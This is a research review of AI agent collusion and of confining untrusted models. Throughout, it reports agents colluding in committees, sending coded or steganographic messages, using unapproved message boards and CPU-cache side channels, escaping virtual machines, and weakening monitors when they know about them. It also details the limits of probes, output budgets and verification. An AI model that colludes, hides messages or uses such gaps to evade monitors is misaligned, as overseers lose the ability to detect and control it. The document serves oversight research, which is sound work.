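If training has left a model with a tendency to collude, every copy shares it, but what each instance does also depends on its instructions and the conversation so far. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, secretly invited copies of one Qwen model to push a committee towards the wrong decision, and told them the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in (they agreed in private or voted for the wrong option) and 560 refused. The cases before the committees varied, which may explain part of the split,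 but an instance that assumed its copies would cooperate would still have been wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

The communication path between instances depends on how the operator runs them, such as whether they share a cache or a message board. Agents can also find paths that the operator overlooked. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, OpenAI had intended to keep its agents separate, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages by a route it had not approved. About 700 of them then coordinated an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Nobody was monitoring the channel they found, so they didn't need to disguise their messages.

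Copies of a model may also coordinate without secret messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. A monitor that searches for coded messages might miss this kind of coordination.

Identical weights seem most useful for establishing a shared code. If copies of a model tend to settle on the same obvious convention, as Schroeder de Witt's argument suggests, a copy should be better than other models at decoding another copy's messages.

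Researchers tested whether models from early 2025 could send each other coded messages. The sender encoded a short message by a method of its own choice, using a secret key that the researchers supplied. The reader had the key but had to work out the method, and neither model could run code. OpenAI's o3-mini was particularly good at encoding, but DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as often as another copy of o3-mini did, so sharing weights with the sender gave no advantage.

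Copies did somewhat better when the models also had to come up with the key. GPT-4.1 could decode half of the messages it had correctly encoded, and other models were less successful. The researchers then trained one version of GPT-4.1 further on a narrow set of texts, which made it favour a particular key. After that, no other model could decode its messages. Extra training that only some instances received can therefore act as a shared secret, but the general knowledge most models share apparently can't. An overseer who keeps a copy of the specially trained model has the same advantage as the colluders.

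These tests are nearly two years old, and the models often failed because they made simple calculation mistakes. That obstacle has since weakened. Rose and colleagues cite a June 2026 study in which models with coding tools carried out secure steganography.

Researchers also dispute where models' conventions come from. In an earlier experiment, language models seemed to develop conventions spontaneously while playing a "naming game", in which partners succeed by choosing the same name. Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. If so, a monitor trained on similar text may have learned the same conventions, which would make codes that use them easier to read.

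Agents can also develop a code through experience. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of frontier agents learned to signal confidential information to each other while repeating a shared task. They did so even though they started without a code, their instructions forbade disclosure, and a monitor checked each message.

### Shorthand in simulated societies

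In September 2026, The Guardian reported that AI agents in simulated societies had developed a shorthand that people found hard to follow. The agents ran on Emergence World, a platform built by the New York laboratory Emergence. The platform is meant to show how agents behave over weeks or months, because most tests last only minutes or hours (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). The agents have roles and memories, earn and spend an internal currency, and vote on the rules of their society.

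Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) gives several examples. Agents built on Mistral's models used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that past behaviour would affect how others judged them. Anthropic's agents apparently called independent reviewers "cold hands". One described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which seems to mean a study that became more precise after three reviews. Some remarks by DeepSeek's agents are still hard to interpret.

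There is little reason to think the agents were hiding anything, although the headline calls their phrases secret codes. Baronchelli, who has studied the spread of conventions for twenty years, points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Human professions develop jargon in the same way. Steganography also depends on messages looking ordinary, and these phrases attracted attention because they looked unusual. The whole conversation was on record, so readers could work out many of the meanings from context.

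The evidence of concealment would be stronger if agents used obscure wording mainly for forbidden subjects, or mainly when they believed someone was watching. None of the published accounts reports either pattern.

The jargon still makes oversight harder. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) quotes Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, as saying that observability is not the same as understandability. A monitor can miss a harmful plan written in unfamiliar shorthand, whether or not the agents meant to disguise it. Baronchelli notes that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident also developed shorthand and rules, which helped them coordinate.

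*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) reports that Emergence's agents used less slang when a group included models from different companies. This fits the idea that instances of one model adopt a common vocabulary more easily, but Downes gives no figures. With only eight small populations to compare, the effect could also have other causes.

### Looking inside the agents

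A monitor that reads messages has to recognise a code, or at least notice something odd. Rose and colleagues instead looked for signs of collusion in the agents' activations, using probes. They introduced a set of tests called NARCBench in April 2026, which has three parts:

- The main part consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In collusion runs, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option, and can plan together in private first. In control runs, all four are honest.
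- The next part has six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting.
- The last part is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and tells a partner through ordinary table talk when to bet more. The pair invents a new code before each of 20 games. Another 20 games have no collusion.

The researchers trained the probe only on the committees. It learns a direction **d** in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent with activations **z** then gets the score

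*s* = **z** · **d**,

which is higher the more its internal state resembles a colluder's. The researchers tried five ways of turning the agents' results into a verdict on the group. One takes the highest score. Another, which assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, since hidden signalling may change how agents process the same conversation.

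The researchers tested four open models and reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the best method for each model, the AUROC was 1.00 on the committees, 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack and 0.72 to 0.93 on the other tasks.

An operator would not know in advance which detection method was best. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one method scored 0.99 on blackjack and another scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Detection was also harder in larger groups. For a Qwen model on the six other tasks, the best score fell from 0.88 when two of four agents colluded to 0.64 when two of eight did.

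A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. On those six tasks, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. On blackjack, one method caught every collusion run with no false alarms, but the test included only 20 honest games, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

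The researchers gave the same blackjack conversations to language models acting as judges:

| Judge and what it was given | Collusion games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, also given examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
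| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also given examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

The Qwen judge did very badly even though it was the same model as the players. Sharing weights with colluders doesn't reveal a code they agreed on in private.

Claude scored perfectly even though the examples it saw used different codes, which shows that the table talk contained evidence of the code. The blackjack signals were therefore not undetectable in Hopper and colleagues' sense. The last row, where Claude caught 11 of 20, is the comparison that best matches the probes' own training. The probes did better for an operator who doesn't know what kind of collusion to expect.

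### Collusion that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the researchers had told the colluders to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents without such instructions. Two agents checked each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug prevented them from sending enough information to check it properly. The researchers counted it as collusion when agents approved the work anyway, which happened in 229 of 480 rounds.

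The committee-trained probe transferred only partly. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were at chance. A transcript monitor would also have had trouble, because the agents mentioned their collusion in only two of the 229 rounds when explaining or reflecting on their verdicts. However, the researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or shown poor judgement. If many of these cases were carelessness, a good collusion detector should not have flagged them.

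Mohsin and Rahman got a different result with conversations that the designers of this task released. Their probe performed at chance, but a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly. The success of a transcript monitor therefore depends heavily on whether the agents have any reason to avoid discussing their collusion.

Rose and colleagues also simulated part of the Hugging Face incident with a larger gpt-oss model. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents shared a solution on a message board after reading a request for help. Four cases are too few to test a detector properly, but the low rate suggests this model seldom colludes in this way without encouragement.

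### The instruction or the decision

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman argued that the probes could have scored well just by detecting the instruction to collude, even if they could not tell whether an agent had decided to follow it. Every colluder in NARCBench had received that instruction, and no honest agent had.

The experiments used 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's scenarios, with three to eight agents in each, and 1,476 code reviews. Several kinds of agent served as controls. "Refusers" received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to follow it. "Free choosers" all received the same prompt, which let them decide whether to collude. Other agents had a private channel and extra instructions for an honest purpose.

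The researchers compared three probes. The first followed the NARCBench method and was trained only on colluders and the honest agents around them. The second, a stronger version, was also trained on the refusers and the other controls. The third, a "decision probe", was trained to distinguish free choosers who joined from those who refused, so it could not use the instruction to tell them apart.

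| Test | NARCBench method | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined against those who refused (AUROC) | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusion attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19% to 45%, depending on the training examples |

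The NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. Mohsin and Rahman's own version of AcMAS, another published detector, had the same weakness, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The stronger probe's apparent success may partly reflect a difference in the prompts, since the refusers' prompts contained a note that the colluders' prompts lacked. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The drop was smaller with two other models and in the code reviews, where the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may also have come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input. In another test, which avoids that problem, the stronger probe raised an alarm in 59% of runs where agents had received the instruction but never acted on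 it, compared with 90% of runs where they did act.

Scoring after the vote also inflated the results. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the wrong option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Language-model judges' AUROC fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore recommend scoring every attempt, successful or not, before its outcome is known.

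The decision probe shows that activations contain some information about the agent's own choice. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not improve the probe, and its worst false alarms came from agents that were cooperating honestly in private.

To test the probes without an instruction to collude, the researchers trained the colluders' goal into the weights of some agents and gave all agents the same honest prompt. The stronger probe separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.93. This is the best evidence that probes can detect a goal, not just an instruction. But the probes may have responded to some other trace left by training on the colluders' replies, and the test covered only ten scenarios. At its original threshold, the stronger probe flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs, while the decision probe flagged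 no honest runs but caught only 14% of the runs with collusion.

Erasing the direction that the probe reads reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not. The model therefore seems to use this part of its activations when it colludes. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude, so Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it represents holding an active goal more than deciding to pursue it.

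### What each kind of monitor misses

Transcript monitors are easy to deploy and work with closed models. They catch collusion that agents discuss openly, and a strong model that has seen similar signals can catch a disguised one. They miss collusion that leaves no evidence in the transcript. In 57% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. Even a classifier that knew which option every public message supported caught only 5% of all attempts. Attempts without public arguments for the wrong option usually failed, so the missed cases were less harmful on average, but an agent whose attempt fails undetected may try again.

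The stronger probe caught 77% of those quiet attempts. Much of that advantage came from detecting an instruction that the transcript monitors did not have access to. Detecting the instruction is still useful if an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input, or if the operator cannot inspect the prompts for some other reason. It is much less useful if many honest agents refuse such instructions, because the probe may flag them too.

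If collusion is rare, false alarms are a serious problem for either kind of monitor. Suppose one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion. A probe that catches 86% of those discussions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The best decision probe, which catches 45% at the same false alarm rate, would raise about 22.

Agents that know about a probe can also make it less effective. One version of Mohsin and Rahman's monitor caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when the agents knew about it, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody in these studies trained agents to defeat the probe, which would be a harder test.

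A probe examines the agent rather than the channel, so in principle it could flag an instance that was signalling through a shared cache or response times, which a transcript would not show. These experiments did not test this possible advantage, because all the agents communicated in text.

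## Confining untrusted models: containment tests and limits on outgoing data

In the collusion experiments, the agents could always write to one another. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes agents that had no permitted way to communicate. Some still exchanged messages through hardware they shared.

### OpenAI's containment test

The test followed a security failure on 20 September, when one of OpenAI's research models was working on a search task without direct internet access. After its searches failed, it found a gap in the network settings and reached an outside chatbot. According to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese news report from Huxiu, the model sent the chatbot a question about the capital of France and got the answer "Paris". A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a reviewer confirmed it, but the automatic stop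 failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to end the run by hand. OpenAI then suspended all training, evaluation and internal use of its strongest models with tools for 11 days.

OpenAI used teams of its own agents to look for more gaps. It told them to reach an outside server that OpenAI controlled, cross internal security boundaries, and exchange information with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents worked on copies of OpenAI's research systems and had the source code, the settings, and notes on possible weaknesses. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens.

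For the communication tests, OpenAI put agents in separate virtual machines, which make one physical computer behave like several. The agents had no network connection to each other and no shared file they could write to. Antipov (2026), in *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент*, reports that the researchers told the agents to pass on secrets made up for the test. The agents did so through the processor's cache and, in another test, through shared storage. Other tests revealed paths through competition for processor time and through a cache in the offline copy of the web that OpenAI uses for training.

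Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* points out that security researchers had already used cache channels to move data between virtual machines, and that network monitoring software would not detect them. The new result is that AI agents could operate both ends of such a channel.

According to Huxiu, the researchers told the agents where to look or supplied the code in most of the communication tests, while Antipov says they did so in "many". In at least one test, the researchers only suggested a weakness, and the agents turned it into a working channel and agreed on a code themselves. OpenAI described most of the channels as slow and hard to use, and added checks to detect attempts to use them.

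Huxiu gives no speeds for these channels, so their capacity is unclear, but even one bit a minute would leak a 64-bit key in about an hour.

### Ability without a motive of their own

The studies of shared caches and batches did not show whether a model could communicate through a side effect. OpenAI's test shows that agents can do this through hardware side effects, at least when they can run code and have detailed documentation. The test provides little evidence about side effects inside the service that runs the model, such as those from shared quantization scales or key-value caches, because the agents used the machines that ran their own code.

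The test also does not show that agents would try this unprompted, because the researchers told them to communicate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents do without such instructions. According to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the roughly 1,200 agents involved sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. While searching an internal software repository, they noticed traces of other agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

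*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices into what the agents had done and why. The incident shows that some agents will use a forbidden path without being asked. But the agents used a message board, which is faster and easier to read than most of the hardware channels were. In September, the research model also used a software service designed to carry data. Agents might turn to slower channels if operators closed all the convenient ones, but neither incident tested that.

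### Why isolation was incomplete

Before the test, OpenAI had already reconfigured its research environments to remove shared services that might be vulnerable, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in August. But removing a shared service does not separate two virtual machines that run on the same processor.

A new defence can create a new shared resource. OpenAI no longer lets frontier models reach the live internet during training. The models practise on a large stored collection of web pages instead, which prevents them from affecting outside websites. However, the system that serves those pages contained one of the caches that agents used to communicate.

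OpenAI cannot disconnect its research systems completely, because staff need outside connections to run and monitor experiments. In some tests, AI agents started with control of the host machine and tried to get out through internal services with limited outside access. Antipov reports that they found weaknesses in nearly every service they examined. Other agents found ways to escape a virtual machine and run code on the host.

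As OpenAI fixed the problems, its agents found far fewer new ones. This suggests that the fixes worked against these agents, but Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects stronger models may find weaknesses that today's models miss. An operator who can't be sure they have found every path can still limit how much data leaves through the paths that must stay open.

### A budget for an agent's messages

In May 2026, Metere, of the software company Enclawed, proposed a limit on the hidden data an agent can send out. All of the agent's outgoing text passes through a program called a reference monitor, which can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. The monitor estimates how much hidden data each message could carry and deducts that amount from a budget, without having to determine whether the message contains a secret.

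Each destination has its own budget, which works like a bucket of bits that refills at a steady rate. If the bucket holds B bits and refills at *r* bits per second, the charges over *t* seconds cannot exceed

B + *rt*.

Suppose the bucket holds 600 bits and refills at 0.1 bit per second. A message includes 100 random-looking characters, each from an alphabet of 64. Each character could carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the monitor deducts 600 bits, which empties the bucket. The agent would have to wait 100 minutes before sending a second message of the same kind, or the monitor would cancel it. Over a day, the agent could use at most 600 + 8,640 = 9,240 bits, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

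A full bucket has room for nine copies of a 64-bit key, so a short secret can leave at once, however slowly the bucket refills. An agent that can write to ten destinations also has ten budgets. To protect keys, an operator therefore needs a small bucket and a short list of destinations as well as a slow refill.

The budget works alongside stages that try to destroy hidden data. Some remove features that have no legitimate use, without changing what a reader sees. Others standardise the formatting or wording, and an optional stage has a language model rewrite the whole message. Metere tested fifteen methods of hiding data in text, images, sound and the timing of messages. With every stage active, fourteen had a residual capacity of zero. The other method uses a property of images that the monitor cannot erase without ruining them. The monitor restricts it to eight levels, so each image can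 carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits this way.

Even for these methods, a very small leak could produce a result of zero, because the calculation subtracts an allowance for chance and treats any negative result as zero. None of the text methods hid information in the choice of facts, the kind of code that survived paraphrasing in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. Metere's rewriting stages are also designed to keep a message's meaning, so they would probably leave such a code intact. The budget offers limited protection against it, because a coded choice of facts can look as random to the monitor as an ordinary one.

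### The cost of blocking

Full enforcement can interfere with legitimate work. Metere deliberately overestimates how much a message could hide, so the monitor may count an ordinary attachment or a random-looking order number against an agent's limit. It may also rewrite or cancel a long block of code or a carefully formatted table.

By default, the monitor therefore applies only the stages that should not damage ordinary messages. The other stages only record what they would have done, until the operator has seen how they would affect normal traffic.

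| Setting | Average reduction in capacity, text and timing methods | Effect on legitimate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.2% | Designed to leave visible content unchanged |
| Full enforcement | 100% | May delay, alter or block some |

Under the default setting, four of the text methods delivered their whole message. The monitor detected every attempt but did not intervene. Metere describes the gap between 60.2% and 100% as a trade-off for avoiding false alarms at installation. The tests measured how much hidden data got through but not how many useful messages full enforcement would block, so an operator would have to measure that on real traffic.

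Random delays add little overhead but only reduce the capacity of a timing channel. Rounding the sending times to a fixed grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a constant rate closed the channel in the test, because the intervals no longer depended on when the agent tried to send. Constant-rate release is not the default because it makes users wait.

Even then, an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message, which may be enough in the strategic confinement problem.

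### Recomputing a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much of a model's weights an attacker can hide in the model's answers. A trusted machine recomputes a sample of the answers and looks for differences, which is possible because the operator knows how untampered answers are produced.

An honest server can give many different answers to the same prompt because it samples tokens at random. An operator can still check its output, since the random numbers come from a program that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or "seed". If the operator records the seed, the prompt, the settings and the model version, there is usually only one token that the server should have drawn at each point.

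Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%. The software uses the seed to draw a number between 0 and 1, and picks "cat" if the number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.35, the token has to be "cat". If it is 0.59999, a tiny rounding difference could legitimately produce "dog", so the trusted machine has to accept either token.

In these experiments, only about 2% of tokens were "branching points" of this kind. If each one allowed two choices, a 500-token answer could carry about 10 bits on average, or 0.02 bit per token. Without the check, the same answer could carry up to 500 bits if each token has one bit of entropy. Rinberg and colleagues treat the 2% figure as a simplification, partly because an attacker might find prompts with more branching points.

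The system checks answers in three steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server re-examines a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. It estimates how likely each token would have been in an honest run with the same seed.
3. The security team investigates large or repeated discrepancies.

The isolated server can process the prompt and the finished answer together instead of generating the answer again. This typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second, and it also prevents one harmless difference from changing the rest of the answer.

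An operator may not need to check many answers to catch a careless attacker. Suppose a service sends out one terabyte of text a day, as 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1% of them contain stolen data, a random sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the traffic, would include about 1,000 bad ones. The attacker can avoid detection only by making changes small enough to pass as rounding differences, which limits how much data it can send out.

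### How long a theft would take

To measure that freedom, Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the check would accept at each point. If only one token is acceptable, it can carry no hidden information. A choice of two can carry one bit, and a choice of four can carry two bits. Some tokens score badly even without tampering, so the system has to tolerate a few apparent errors. If a low-scoring token is still among the model's eight most likely tokens, for instance, the calculation counts it as log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For a less likely token, the calculation assumes the attacker could have chosen any token in the vocabulary.

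They tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the check reduced the information that an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, which is the basis of their estimate of more than 200 days for stealing a one-terabyte model. If D is the amount of data, V the service's daily output and *f* the fraction that an attacker can still use, the theft takes

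*t* = D / (*f*V) days.

With 1,000 gigabytes of output a day and *f* = 0.005, at most 5 gigabytes of stolen data can leave each day:

| Data | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| A model of 1 terabyte | 1 day | 200 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 6 hours | 50 days |
| 1 gigabyte of documents | 86 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| A customer file of 1 megabyte | Less than 0.1 second | 17 seconds |

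These times assume that the attacker can use all of the service's traffic and that an accomplice can collect it. A service with a tenth of the output would take ten times as long to leak the same data. The check gives an operator months to discover the theft of a large model, and the model may lose much of its value in that time. However, the check offers almost no protection for a password.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives it as 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest 500-token answer would produce five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% about one such answer in 20 would produce a false alarm. The security team would therefore have to look for patterns across many answers, and the paper does not establish how best to combine the scores.

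The prompts were also ordinary. Rinberg and colleagues assume an attacker can choose prompts, seeds and sampling settings, but they did not search for the combination that leaves the most freedom. A determined attacker could therefore exceed the measured 0.5%. An operator might reduce that freedom by making the calculation more repeatable, for instance with a batch-invariant mode like vLLM's.

The check can't detect messages that the model itself learned during training to hide, which is a more basic limit for anyone worried about collusion between models. It verifies only that the server ran the right model correctly, so answers containing such messages will still pass when compared with the trusted copy's. An operator would need another test, such as the steganographic gap, to detect them.

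### Comparing the measures

Operators can remove a shared resource, add noise to it, limit what leaves the system, or verify the output. Each depends on different assumptions:

| Measure | What it assumes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing shared resources | The operator has found everything the parties share | More hardware or slower service | Permitted messages and any overlooked sharing |
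| Adding noise | The sender cannot repeat the message often enough to overcome it | Delays or less accurate results | A slower version of the same channel |
| Limiting output | All output passes through the monitor, which does not underestimate its capacity | Delayed, altered or blocked messages | Short secrets, the choice of facts, and paths around the monitor |
| Verifying output | The checking server, its copy of the model and the logs are trustworthy | Extra computation and false alarms to investigate | Messages from the model itself, timing and shared hardware |

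Removing a shared resource is the most reliable of these where practical, because two agents cannot signal through something they do not share, however capable they are. Giving each agent its own physical machine would close the processor-cache channel between them, but they might still share storage or a network service. The added overhead depends on how much the sharing saves. Separate quantization scales add almost no overhead, while separate key-value caches can delay replies considerably.

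Adding noise to an existing system is easier than making its observable behaviour constant, but noise protects less the longer a sender can keep repeating its message. Constant behaviour gives stronger protection, as the results for message timing show, but the system then has to run at the speed of its slowest case.

A limit on output works well when the agent has little to send and the secret is large. An internal agent that may send 10 megabytes a day would need about 274 years to leak a terabyte, even if every byte were stolen data. A public chat service can't set such a low limit, because its customers are paying for the output. Verification works better there, since it leaves customers' output intact while reducing the fraction of traffic an attacker can use.

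Operators who rely on verification or the budget also have to isolate the hardware and watch for escapes, because neither measure covers every channel. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels, such as timing or cache access, but OpenAI's agents communicated through channels of this kind. For the budget, Metere's monitor covers only the data that passes through it, and Metere assumes that the agent has not taken over the host.

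OpenAI combines several barriers for this reason. Containers restrict the files and processes that an agent can reach, virtual machines separate it from the host, and network and cloud controls restrict what the host can reach. These layers can still fail together if they depend on the same service or mistaken assumption. In September, the monitor raised an alarm and the reviewer confirmed it, but the model kept running because the automatic stop failed.
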